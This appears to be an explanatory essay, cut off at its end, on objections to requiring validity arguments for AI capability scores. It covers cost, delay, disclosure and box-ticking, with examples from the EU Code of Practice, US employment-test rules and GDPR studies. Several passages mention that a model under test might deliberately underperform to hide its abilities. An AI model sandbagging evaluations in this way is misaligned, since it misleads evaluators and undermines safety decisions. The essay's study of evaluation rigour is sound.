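# Objections to requiring validity arguments for AI scores: cost, delay, disclosure and box-ticking

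## What a validity argument is and when an AI score would need one

A validity argument is a written explanation of the reasons and evidence for drawing a conclusion from a test score and basing a decision on that conclusion. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing, where examiners have to justify using an exam mark to judge what a student can do, and then to pass or fail the student. Some researchers now want AI developers to write such arguments for the tests they run on their models, at least where a score decides whether a legal duty or a safety commitment applies. Critics object that the burden would outweigh the benefits, and that in some cases the requirement would reduce safety.

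### How a score comes to trigger a duty

Developers often do not know what an AI model can do until they have trained and tested it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual testing procedure in four steps. Evaluators first work out how a model could cause harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. They then design proxy tasks, which are safe or simpler substitutes for the dangerous one, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release or stopping training until it has dealt with the risk.

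Elicitation is testers' effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. They may write better prompts, allow more computing time per question, add software tools or train the model further, and they often test a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

The action in the last step depends on a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which a law or a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy that predates the company's February 2026 rewrite and pairs "Capability Thresholds" with "Required Safeguards". Anthropic also kept a list of other capabilities that might call for stronger safeguards, but it had not yet settled the threshold or the response for them.

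A threshold claim is a statement that a model is above or below such a level. Most of the dispute concerns the below-threshold claim, that the model lacks the dangerous ability, because it lets a developer go ahead without the stronger safeguards. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this claim rests on an assumption developers usually leave unstated: if evaluators could not get the model to do well on the proxy tasks, it probably cannot do the dangerous thing either.

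### From a score of 41 to a release decision

The standard way to break down such a claim comes from the testing theorist Michael Kane. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) argues that what gets validated is a particular interpretation or use of the scores, not the test itself. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, summarize his approach as a chain of four inferences: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Kane calls the statement of the chain and its assumptions the "interpretation-use argument" and reserves "validity argument" for the later evaluation of the evidence for them. Here "validity argument" covers both.

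Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, carry Kane's approach over to machine learning and give it a compact form:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the inference someone wants to draw. M(F) alone rarely yields I, so whoever draws the inference usually has to write down A and check whether it holds.

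An invented example shows what a validity argument contains. Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can give a novice substantial help in producing a dangerous virus. Nobody can safely test this directly, so the developer writes 100 questions about harmless laboratory procedures that went wrong, each asking for the most likely cause. It sets the cut-off at 50 correct answers. The model gets 41, so the developer declares it below the threshold and releases it with ordinary safeguards.

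In scoring, the developer turns the model's answers into the number 41, assuming that the marking captures what matters in those answers. The assumption fails if the answer key accepts only one cause where a competent biologist would accept three. It also fails if the model refused twelve questions and the marker counted each refusal as an error, because the 41 then partly measures the model's tendency to refuse.

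*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a failure in the scoring step of R-Judge, a benchmark on which a model reads records of AI agents' behavior and labels each one safe or unsafe. R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of unsafe records in the set, so its F1 is 2π/(1+π). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 records are labeled "unsafe", so the program would score 0.690 without reading any of them, enough to pass a rule that required an F1 of 0.65. That score is also higher than those of five of the 21 real models that gave usable verdicts, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

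Generalization is the step from a score of 41 on these questions to the claim that the model would get roughly 41% of questions of the same kind right. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together suffice for this step: the test items are independent of the model (it did not train on them), they are a random sample from one population, and there are enough of them. The example already has too few questions. With 41 correct out of 100, the standard error is √(0.41 × 0.59 / 100), or about 0.049, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to about 51%, which includes the cut-off. With 400 questions and the same share of correct answers, the interval would shrink to about 36% to 46%, and the claim would at least pass this step.

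Most of the difficulty is in extrapolation. The developer has to infer from answers to written questions about harmless procedures whether the model could give real help with a dangerous virus. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for a below-threshold claim, success at the proxy task must be *necessary* for success at the dangerous one. Only then does failure at the proxy rule out the danger. If the model could help a novice in some other way, such as by suggesting a simpler procedure in which less goes wrong, a poor troubleshooting score rules out very little. For an above-threshold claim, success at the proxy must be *sufficient* for the dangerous ability. The same test can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for the other.

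The score also depends on elicitation. If the developer used plain prompts, and a determined user with a search tool and ten attempts per question could get the model to 58, then 41 reflects the developer's effort rather than the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators may be able to justify the assumption that elicitation was good enough when the concern is misuse by people, provided that testers have better access to the model than the public has. They see no way to justify it at present for harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, because evaluators would have to come close to the limit of the model's abilities, and the model might underperform on purpose.

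Ordinary benchmarks give some reason to worry about extrapolation. Freiesleben and Zezulka review studies of ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark. When researchers rebuilt it using the original collection procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better and gives much weaker support to claims about absolute error rates. Capability thresholds rely on the less well supported kind of claim, since a cut-off of 50 is an absolute number. Safety benchmarks may give even weaker support, since *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes scores that depend on chains of proxies whose validity is "assumed rather than justified".

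The remaining step is the decision inference. Even if the model cannot give a novice substantial help, the developer still has to show that ordinary safeguards are therefore enough and that 50 was the right cut-off. Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024), in *The interpretation-use argument*, list a defensible cut-score among the common assumptions at this step. Cook and Hatala use a medical example to show that a decision can fail even when the measurement is sound. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. But doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer, the results lead to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome.

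Kane compares the inferences to the spans of a bridge. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the same comparison to argue that one failed inference can be enough to invalidate the conclusion, so researchers should put their effort into the weakest one. Kane offered the four steps "as examples and not as a checklist" (quoted by Raymond and colleagues), so a developer could reasonably make elicitation a separate step.

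How much argument a score needs depends on the decisions based on it. A leaderboard number that nobody acts on needs little. Cook and Hatala ask for more and better evidence as the consequences of a wrong decision become more serious, and a score that determines whether a legal duty applies is near the top of that scale.

### Two proposals and a shorter test

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would build the requirement into regulation. They list three assumptions behind tests of existing models: that evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing harm, that the proxy tasks are valid, and that elicitation was adequate. They list seven for forecasts about future models. The most demanding of these is probably that warning signs appear long enough before the dangerous ability for testers to catch them.

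Under their proposal, a developer would list its assumptions, justify each one, and publish the list unless doing so were unsafe, for example because it would alert malicious actors to a new method of attack. Third-party experts would assess the justifications. Development and certain deployments would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger, the developer supplied no list, or the justifications were judged inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

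This rule is severe, because Barnett and Thiergart also believe that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions. They still want evaluations to go ahead in that case, since the results are informative, but they rule out using the results to argue that a system is safe. The main effect of their proposal would be to stop developers without a good argument from proceeding, which they can usually do today.

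Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, start from a different problem. They are concerned with AI systems that make claims about people, such as whether an applicant will be a diligent employee, and they propose a "Validity Case" for each claim that has serious consequences. The institution that relies on the claim, together with the provider of the system, would answer seven questions:

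1. What claim will support the decision, about which people and in what setting?
2. Do the observations support the meaning that the institution gives them?
3. What could undermine the inference, such as an omitted factor or a rival explanation?
4. Why does the evidence apply here, to these people and this way of working?
5. What reliance on the output does the evidence justify?
6. Who must answer a challenge from someone whom the decision affects?
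7. When must reliance change, and who can suspend it?

An assessor then reaches one of four findings, each with its own consequence.

| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or measure | The institution reformulates or withdraws it before relying on it |
| The claim is meaningful but the evidence is insufficient | The institution gets better evidence, narrows the use or does not rely on the claim |
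| The evidence supports a limited use | The institution may make that use only, with enforceable restrictions and monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | The institution suspends reliance, investigates and reconsiders past decisions |

Mukundan and colleagues give the example of an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically using a model that predicts who will stay for a year. The model did well on past employees, and managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. Mukundan and colleagues find three claims: a forecast of retention, a judgment of character, and the claim that rejecting people by score improves recruitment. The validation data bear only on the forecast, and only for people hired under the employer's old process. The assessor should require the employer to withdraw the judgment of character and hold off on automatic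 rejection until it has evidence about the actual applicants and the effects of the policy.

The questions apply fairly well to capability thresholds, though Mukundan and colleagues do not use them that way. The findings apply less well. An applicant is protected when an employer drops an unsupported claim about them, but when a developer drops an unsupported claim that a model is below a threshold, nothing changes until a rule determines whether the stronger safeguards apply in the meantime. Barnett and Thiergart have such a rule, and the Validity Case would need one.

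Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues offer a much lighter version in *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a Stanford HAI brief for policymakers. They ask three questions: what exactly is the claim, what did the developer actually test, and do the two match? They distinguish a criterion, which testers can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from a construct, which they cannot, such as intelligence. Their main case is GPQA, a respected benchmark of science questions that companies cite to support broad claims about reasoning. In the virus example, the claim is about help to a novice in a laboratory, but the test consisted of written questions about harmless procedures. The two don't match unless somebody supplies the extrapolation from one to the other. The three questions are a good way to find this gap, and doing so takes a minute. The longer procedures exist because finding the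 gap doesn't show how serious it is.

### What the EU already asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes some way toward such a requirement in its safety and security chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page provides the text. The Code is voluntary and gives the companies that sign it one way to comply with certain duties under the EU AI Act. Those duties bind every provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk", whether or not it has signed. This category is for the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model belongs to it if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computing work. The chairs who led the Code's drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, but warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.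 Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including with fines.

The signatories make a commitment relevant to each link in Kane's chain. Their evaluations must have internal validity, meaning accurate results within the test setting. The glossary suggests showing this by using large enough samples, keeping test data out of training and inspecting outputs, which covers much of scoring and generalization. The evaluations must also have external validity, so that the results can serve as a proxy for behavior outside the test. Elicitation must at least match what the relevant malicious users could manage, and must minimize the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. For the decision step, signatories define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, justify how their use of the tiers keeps risk acceptable, and add a safety margin for errors such as weak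 elicitation.

Before a model goes on the market, the signatory reports all this to the Commission's AI Office. In the report, the signatory justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory also includes the relevant test results, an account of how the developer scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

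These measures require a good deal of evidence, and most of what they leave out is reasoning. The justification concerns whether the risk as a whole is acceptable, and no measure requires the signatory to trace it back, step by step, to particular scores. External validity "may be shown by" documenting the test environment, its variety and how it differs from the real world. The developer in the virus example could record that it used written questions and harmless procedures without arguing that its conclusion holds despite these differences. Signatories must explain their assumptions about how people will use the model, but the Code has no equivalent requirement for the assumptions behind the tests. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too, but the Code does not require outside experts to review the justification, and the signatory itself decides whether the risk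 is acceptable.

In one case, a benchmark score directly changes what a signatory must do. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one if it scores no higher on suitable lightweight benchmarks, raises no materially different risk scenario and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The signatory may then skip the independent outside evaluation and the public summary of its report. It must justify that the model meets these criteria, which is effectively a below-threshold claim. An argument that the chosen benchmarks track the risk in question would make that justification much stronger.

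### What a validity argument is not

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It is broader than a validity argument because it has to cover safeguards, security and monitoring as well as what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart treat the justification of test assumptions as one part of it. A developer might have a sound validity argument that its model is above a threshold, but no safety case because its safeguards are weak.

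A reporting template is a set of headings to fill in. Templates help reviewers find information, and a validity argument could use Kane's four inferences as its headings. But a developer can fill in every heading truthfully (number of questions, date of the test, tools available to the model) and never connect the score to the conclusion. Mukundan and colleagues, who propose a template themselves, say that a completed one alone gives no assurance. Calling a test "validated" gives no assurance either, because, as Cook and Hatala note, the word means only that somebody collected evidence, which may have been unfavorable.

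Publishing results is also different from making a validity argument. A company can publish every score without giving a reason to believe the conclusions it draws from them, and it can send a full validity argument to a regulator confidentially.

Critics raise five objections to making validity arguments compulsory:

1. Writing and reviewing the arguments adds work for people who could otherwise be running tests or building safeguards.
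2. Large developers can absorb that work more easily than small ones, so the requirement favors them.
3. Waiting for a finished argument holds up precautionary action, which means applying safeguards before anyone has established that the model needs them.
4. An argument detailed enough to check may give away hazardous parts of the test and so create an information hazard, the harm that can follow from publishing true information.
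5. Developers will respond with box-ticking, or compliance theater, and produce a document that has no effect on the decision it should justify.

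## How much work the requirement adds

The objection from cost rests on three premises:

1. A validity argument takes substantial work.
2. Developers would not do that work without the requirement.
3. The work improves decisions too little to justify its cost.

All three premises have to hold. If developers have already done most of the work, even a long document can take little effort to produce, and an argument that takes a lot of work may still be worth having if it prevents a bad release. The second and third premises are also in some tension. A developer that already has the evidence for its below-threshold claim would mostly just have to write it up. A developer without the evidence would have much more to do, but it has been relying on a claim it can't support, and a regulator gains more from finding that out. Critics can answer that the missing evidence would not have changed the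 decision, or that no developer can get it, however much it spends, in which case the requirement amounts to a ban.

### Evidence, writing and review

Gathering evidence probably costs the most. Suppose the developer in the virus example wants to know whether models that score higher on written questions give more practical help. It could have novices attempt a harmless laboratory procedure, some using the model and others only a search engine. It would then repeat the study with several models. That takes a laboratory, supervisors and enough participants to detect a difference. Even the simpler job of expanding the test from 100 questions to 400 means paying biologists to write and check 300 more.

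The people who ran the tests have to spend time writing the argument, stating each assumption and connecting it to the evidence. This is fairly quick if they recorded their choices during testing, but slow if they have to work out afterwards why, for example, they set the cut-off at 50.

Review takes outside experts' time. As a rough guide, reviewers spent four person-months on one safety case from the AI company Google DeepMind. If 15 providers (the upper end of what the EU Code's chairs expected) each submitted one document of that size a year, review would take 60 person-months, or five people working full-time. A validity argument covers less than a safety case, but a provider might need several. Five salaries are a small expense for a regulator. The shortage of qualified reviewers may matter more, since the same people could be testing models.

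Only what the mandate adds to existing practice counts against it. For a company that has signed the EU Code, the addition looks roughly like this:

| Cost | What signatories already do | What a mandate would add |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Run tests with internal and external validity, using elicitation that at least matches what relevant malicious users could manage | Studies of any step that the existing tests leave unsupported, often extrapolation |
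| Writing | Justify in detail why the overall risk is acceptable, and report results and methods | A chain of reasons from each decisive score to the conclusion |
| Review | Report to the AI Office, and normally have outside evaluators test the model | Outside experts' assessment of the reasoning |

A critic who counts all testing as work added by the requirement therefore overestimates the added work. The requirement can still add more than the writing a supporter might count, because a developer may find while preparing the argument that it needs another study. More of the work would be new for developers with no comparable duties.

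### Employment tests since 1978

The United States has required something similar of employers for almost fifty years. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, which cover tests and other selection procedures, a numerical result can require an employer to show that a procedure is valid. They are therefore probably the closest long-running precedent for a mandate on AI scores.

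Under the four-fifths rule, the employer divides each group's selection rate by that of the race, sex or ethnic group with the highest rate. If it selects 60% of the applicants from one group and 30% from another, the ratio is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 2024). In this example, the second group would need a selection rate of 48% to reach 0.8.

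The Guidelines make an exception to the rule for differences that are based on small numbers and are not statistically significant. Suppose the employer had only ten applicants from each group and chose six from one and three from the other. The ratio would still be 0.5, but a gap at least that large would appear about 37% of the time by chance.

If a procedure has an adverse impact, the agencies consider it discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or met certain alternative conditions. The Guidelines accept three kinds of validity study. A criterion-related study uses data to show that the test predicts, or correlates with, important parts of job performance. A content study shows that the test represents important parts of the job, and a construct study shows that it measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well. The employer must also keep documentation of validity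 and look for alternative procedures with less adverse impact. This search for alternatives has no obvious counterpart in tests for dangerous capabilities.

Other parts of the work would be harder for an AI developer. An employer can hire people and later compare their test scores with their job performance, but a developer cannot safely observe whether its model helps someone make a dangerous virus. It needs a substitute, such as the harmless laboratory study, and has to justify it.

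The Guidelines also limit who has to do the work. If the selection process as a whole has no adverse impact, the agencies normally don't expect the employer to validate the parts of the process. An employer that doesn't want to pay for a study can look for a procedure without adverse impact. An AI rule could similarly let a developer accept the stronger safeguards without having to prove that its model needs them. This would remove much of the work in cases where the validity argument could not have changed the decision.

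#### What the official estimates count

The EEOC's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice about renewing the Guidelines' recordkeeping requirement, estimates that the requirement takes employers 15,422,941 hours and costs them about $353.8 million a year. The estimate assumes about 1.85 billion job applications, 30 seconds of data entry for each, and a wage of $22.94 an hour. Across 887,869 employers, this averages about 17 hours, or $398, each.

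The 30 seconds are for recording an applicant's sex, race or ethnicity, and identification number. The estimate leaves out validity studies, so neither the $398 that a supporter of AI validity arguments might cite nor the $353.8 million that a critic might cite is the cost of validation. Burden figures also depend heavily on what the agency counts. In 1996 the EEOC estimated 1,450,000 hours, less than a tenth of the later figure, although the section on keeping records of adverse impact has not changed since 1981.

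Nobody commented when the EEOC invited views on the renewal in late 2024. This is weak evidence that employers don't mind the requirement, since the notice concerned data entry and not validation. The EEOC also had no data to quantify the benefits of the records, so its estimate can't show whether validating tests improves hiring enough to pay for itself, which is what the third premise would need.

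#### Complaints about the method

Some psychologists object more to the quality of the rules than to the time they take to follow. McDaniel, Kepes and Banks argued in 2011 that the Guidelines substantially influence hiring but are inaccurate and inconsistent with professional practice. Tonowski (2015), in *The Uniform Guidelines and Personnel Selection*, replied that the Guidelines are not the main source of the problems McDaniel and his colleagues describe. He argued that the psychological profession has to resolve those problems, and that revising the Guidelines would create new complications and might not help.

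Both sides can cite the text. It still names the 1974 edition of the profession's testing standards and divides evidence into three kinds of study, but it also provides for agencies to evaluate new ways of showing validity as psychologists accept them. Rules for AI are more likely to become outdated because methods change much faster. A mandate that prescribed particular studies could soon require developers to pay for evidence that is no longer very informative. Requiring developers to give reasons but letting them choose the method would avoid this, though it would make their arguments harder to compare and review.

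#### The retreat from the Guidelines in 2026

The Guidelines may not last much longer. On October 16, 2026, the EEOC sent the White House office that reviews regulations a final rule withdrawing the Guidelines' interpretive parts, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). These parts probably include the guidance on adverse impact and validation. The EEOC had projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Until the rule takes effect, the EEOC's version still applies to private employers. The Labor Department has already withdrawn its version, effective October 26.

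In June 2026 the same White House office separately renewed the recordkeeping requirement, without change, until June 30, 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026). A proposal to abolish the requirement has not yet gone out for public comment, but the EEOC will probably discontinue the renewed data collection once the final rule takes effect, according to the National Law Review.

The government's stated reason is constitutional and has little to do with cost. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring rules, removed its references to the Guidelines after a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026. OPM (2026) summarizes the opinion as finding that the Guidelines encourage race-conscious decisions through "disparate impact" liability, which holds employers responsible for unequal results even without intent to discriminate. Former leaders of federal equal-employment agencies dispute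 this, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. They argue that many years of Supreme Court decisions support the opposite conclusion, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that only one justice supported. This dispute wouldn't carry over to AI, because a capability threshold doesn't compare racial groups.

The Justice Department wants to treat selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", and the former officials object. Under such a presumption, a test stands until a challenger shows a flaw in it, which is roughly the opposite of requiring a validity argument. This saves the employer work, but a challenger then has to do that work to expose a bad test, usually with less access to the data.

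Employers won't necessarily save much work if the Guidelines go. Title VII, the federal employment discrimination statute, still requires an employer to show that a test with a disparate impact is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The National Law Review describes the change as removing the roadmap for meeting that burden, but not the burden itself. If that is right, employers would have had to do some of the work the Guidelines describe anyway, and the Guidelines gave them a clearer idea of what would count as proof. A standard for validity arguments could help EU providers in the same way, because they already have to justify their conclusions about risk.

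### How much evaluation is proportionate

The EU uses the legal principle of proportionality to decide when a burden is too heavy. In *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (*Science*, 2026), Mougán, Morlock and colleagues explain that an EU measure has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it is at least minimally effective in serving a legitimate aim, necessary if no less restrictive means would be equally effective, and balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougán and colleagues point out that regulators lack methods for determining when requiring an AI evaluation is proportionate, and warn that without them the rules may be too weak or too burdensome.

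Mougán and colleagues write about evaluations, but the same conditions would apply to an EU requirement for validity arguments about the results. Necessity is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the Stanford HAI brief's three questions about whether a claim matches the test take much less work. If they led to the same decisions, a full validity argument would not be necessary. The questions can only show whether there is a mismatch, so a full argument is easiest to defend when a regulator also needs to know how serious the mismatch is, such as when the score determines whether a legal duty applies.

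The balance test is easier to satisfy, because a measure fails only if its burden clearly outweighs its benefit. Regulators also have some discretion when the assessment is complex and depends on evidence. Both points favor the regulator when estimates of cost and benefit are both poor. A court might therefore let the requirement stand, but that wouldn't show that the requirement is a good idea.

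Reserving expensive work for the models most likely to need it can keep the burden down. Vanschoren (2025) proposes this in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The proposal is his, not the Commission's. He calls the cost of extensive benchmarking a significant practical barrier to compliance but gives no figure.

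Under his proposal, every general-purpose model would first take fairly cheap tests of general capability and efficient tests for harmful manipulation and loss of human control. A model that fell below a set capability level and showed no warning signs would generally be exempt from further extensive safety benchmarking. A model above that level would go on to targeted tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model intended for a high-risk area such as medical diagnosis would also go on to targeted tests, whatever its general capability.

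Testing in tiers saves money on models that are unlikely to be dangerous, but it makes the exemption from closer testing depend on the cheapest tests. Passing the first tier is in effect a below-threshold claim, because the model's low general scores are supposed to show that it doesn't need closer testing for specific dangers. Vanschoren himself warns that a model can score below the frontier on general benchmarks and still have dangerous tendencies. The red flags and the rule for high-risk uses are meant to catch some of these models, but a model with low general scores and unusual knowledge of viruses might still pass.

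The first tier therefore needs a validity argument too, but developers wouldn't each have to write one. Vanschoren would have a multidisciplinary expert group set the capability level. The same group could write one argument for why models below that level rarely pose the risks in question. Each developer would then only have to show that the argument applies to its model, for instance that the model hadn't trained on the test questions. Vanschoren also suggests shared testing infrastructure and open-source safety benchmarks, which would lower the cost of gathering evidence.

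The expert group would have to recheck the shared argument after each benchmark update, because the update could undermine part of it. Vanschoren expects fixed benchmarks to become obsolete as models advance, and thinks safety benchmarks should probably get the six-monthly updates recommended for capability benchmarks.

### When nobody can supply the argument

A stronger objection than the expense of the work is that, for some claims, no amount of work would be enough. Barnett and Thiergart, who would halt developers that lack an adequate justification, think this is true of many assumptions today. A strict mandate would then block the model, and the loss could be far greater than the cost of any document. If a developer expects a model to earn $5 million a day and spends $1 million on its validity argument, a halt would cost more than the argument within the first day. Users would also lose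 the model's benefits.

A simple inequality separates the two costs. The requirement is worthwhile if

pL > C + qH

Here p is the probability that the argument stops a mistaken below-threshold claim, L is the loss this avoids, and C is the added cost of evidence, writing and review. The last term covers the opposite mistake, where q is the probability that a missing justification holds back a model that is actually below the threshold, and H is the resulting loss.

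In an invented example, C is $1 million, a 30-day halt costs $150 million in lost revenue, q is one half, and L is $1 billion. The right-hand side is then $76 million, so p must exceed 7.6%. Making the paperwork free would lower that threshold only to 7.5%. If the rule instead required stronger safeguards that cost $10 million and prevented the harm equally well, the right-hand side would fall to $6 million and the threshold to 0.6%. In this example, what the rule requires when a justification is missing affects the threshold far more than the cost of writing one.

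Supporters can reply that a regulator needs to know when the justification is missing. Suppose the developer in the virus example admits that it has no evidence connecting its written questions to laboratory work. Its model might still be harmless, but the regulator now knows that the score of 41 can't show whether it is, and can ask for a laboratory study, restrict access to the model or require the stronger safeguards. Without the validity argument, the evidence would still be missing, but the regulator might accept the score without question.

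This reply is a good defence of a duty to disclose the gap. It is a weaker defence of an automatic halt, because stopping may not be the best response to an unsupported claim. Under the EU's necessity test, a halt would be hard to defend wherever stronger safeguards would protect people equally well.

Critics can add that regulators already know about the most important gaps, which Barnett and Thiergart listed in 2024. If every developer has to report that it can't rule out deliberate underperformance by its model, the tenth report adds almost nothing to the first. That seems right for gaps that all developers share, and a regulator could reasonably accept a standard statement of them. A validity argument is more useful for gaps that vary from one model to another. One developer may have tested its model with better tools than the public will have, while another used plain prompts and stopped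 after a day. Their scores could be identical, and the regulator couldn't learn from a general list of unsolved problems which developer's claim was weaker.

For misuse by people, a developer that can't justify its claim can often tighten access or strengthen safeguards instead of stopping. The halt objection is hardest to answer for harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, where Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumption about elicitation. If the available safeguards are also inadequate, the regulator has to choose between a halt and a risk that nobody can measure well. A strict mandate commits the regulator to a halt in advance, so its supporters have to show both that the paperwork is affordable and that the danger is serious enough to justify halting.

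## Whether the requirement favors large firms

A cost that looks small to a regulator may still matter to a small company. Critics argue that requiring validity arguments would protect large developers from competition, because much of the cost is fixed and a fixed cost weighs more on a small developer.

Much of the cost probably is fixed. The laboratory study in the virus example, for instance, needs as many participants for a small developer as for a large one. Suppose a firm with revenue R pays a fixed amount F to comply, plus v for every dollar of revenue. As a share of its revenue, the cost is

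F/R + v

The term F/R shrinks as the firm grows, while v stays the same.

In an invented example, a validity argument costs a fixed $1 million. A developer with $20 million in annual revenue spends 5% of it on the argument, and a developer with $20 billion spends 0.005%. The large developer probably has more models to justify, but even ten separate arguments a year would take only 0.05% of its revenue.

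This doesn't yet show that the rule protects large developers. The burden would also have to be heavy enough to stop small firms from entering the market or competing in it, and lawmakers would have to give those firms no relief.

### Compliance costs across the US economy

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated what share of their wage bills firms of different sizes spend on following government rules. They identified the tasks in each occupation that relate to regulation and combined this with wage data from about 1.2 million establishments for 2002 to 2014. The average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on such work, depending on how broadly they defined regulatory tasks.

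This share rises until firms have about 500 employees and then falls, whereas if all the costs were fixed, it would fall steadily as firms got larger. In the later journal version, Trebbi and Zhang put the share for mid-sized firms about 47% above that of the smallest firms and 18% above that of the largest. These figures imply that the share is about 25% higher for the largest firms than for the smallest (1.47/1.18 ≈ 1.25).

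In a research brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers trace this pattern to two causes. Large firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists, which fits the fixed-cost argument. But lawmakers have often made rules lighter for small businesses or exempted them. Mid-sized firms do worst because they get neither the savings nor the exemptions.

The estimates leave out the cost of setting up a compliance system, including learning the rules and getting to know the regulators, which could matter most to new companies. They also can't include companies that regulation kept from opening, since those companies have no wage bill to measure.

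### What happened after the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and applied to both small and large firms. Critics of AI regulation can cite several studies of the GDPR's effects on competition.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor measurement. They visited the sites repeatedly during 2018, appearing as a user in France. One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. The sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, especially those owned by Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%. By the end of the year both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall, although concentration among advertising vendors was still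 6.3% higher.

This is good evidence that regulation can help large firms, at least for a while, but probably not because of fixed costs. The websites chose which vendors to drop, and Johnson and colleagues suggest that the websites may have thought large vendors had better products or posed less legal risk. Similarly, a bank choosing between two AI models might prefer the one from a famous developer with a long validity argument, even if a small rival's argument was just as good. The rebound is harder to interpret, because use of vendors had been growing for years before the law, and because regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020.

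In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) use data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the entry of new ones by 47.2%. Of the 650 German app developers they also surveyed, one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

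In a reply from the University of Oxford (2022), two researchers argue that Google itself removed many of the missing apps. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet a minimum technical standard, then carried out its first large purge of outdated ones. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in one day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store stayed constant between the first and second quarters of 2018, although the GDPR applied there too.

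The reply seriously weakens the claim that a third of apps left because of the GDPR. It weakens the finding on entry less, because Janßen and colleagues also show that the number of new apps fell by about half in Apple's store, where Google's purge can't explain the drop. But they have no comparison group of apps unaffected by the GDPR, so the 47.2% figure may include the effects of other causes. They also count apps, not companies, so they can't show how much market share large developers gained.

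*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) uses seven years of records from a cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar US firms, excluding multinationals. It estimates that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by 22.4% for the average firm, and by less for larger firms. However, data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. These estimates cover running costs and don't include effects on innovation.

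Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied 276,638 patent-holding firms outside the EU. After the GDPR took effect, profits fell by 2.1% at technology firms with more exposure to European consumers, though sales did not fall. Smaller companies bore most of the burden, and the effect faded after a year. Frey and Presidente don't claim to have shown that the GDPR caused the fall in profits, and their database has relatively few small, young firms.

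Together, these studies support the claim that the same duties can be harder on small firms than on large ones, but give much less support to the claim that the disadvantage is large or permanent. None of them isolates the cost of having to write down reasons, because the GDPR also restricted how firms could use personal data and reduced some firms' advertising revenue.

### Fewer developers and much larger budgets

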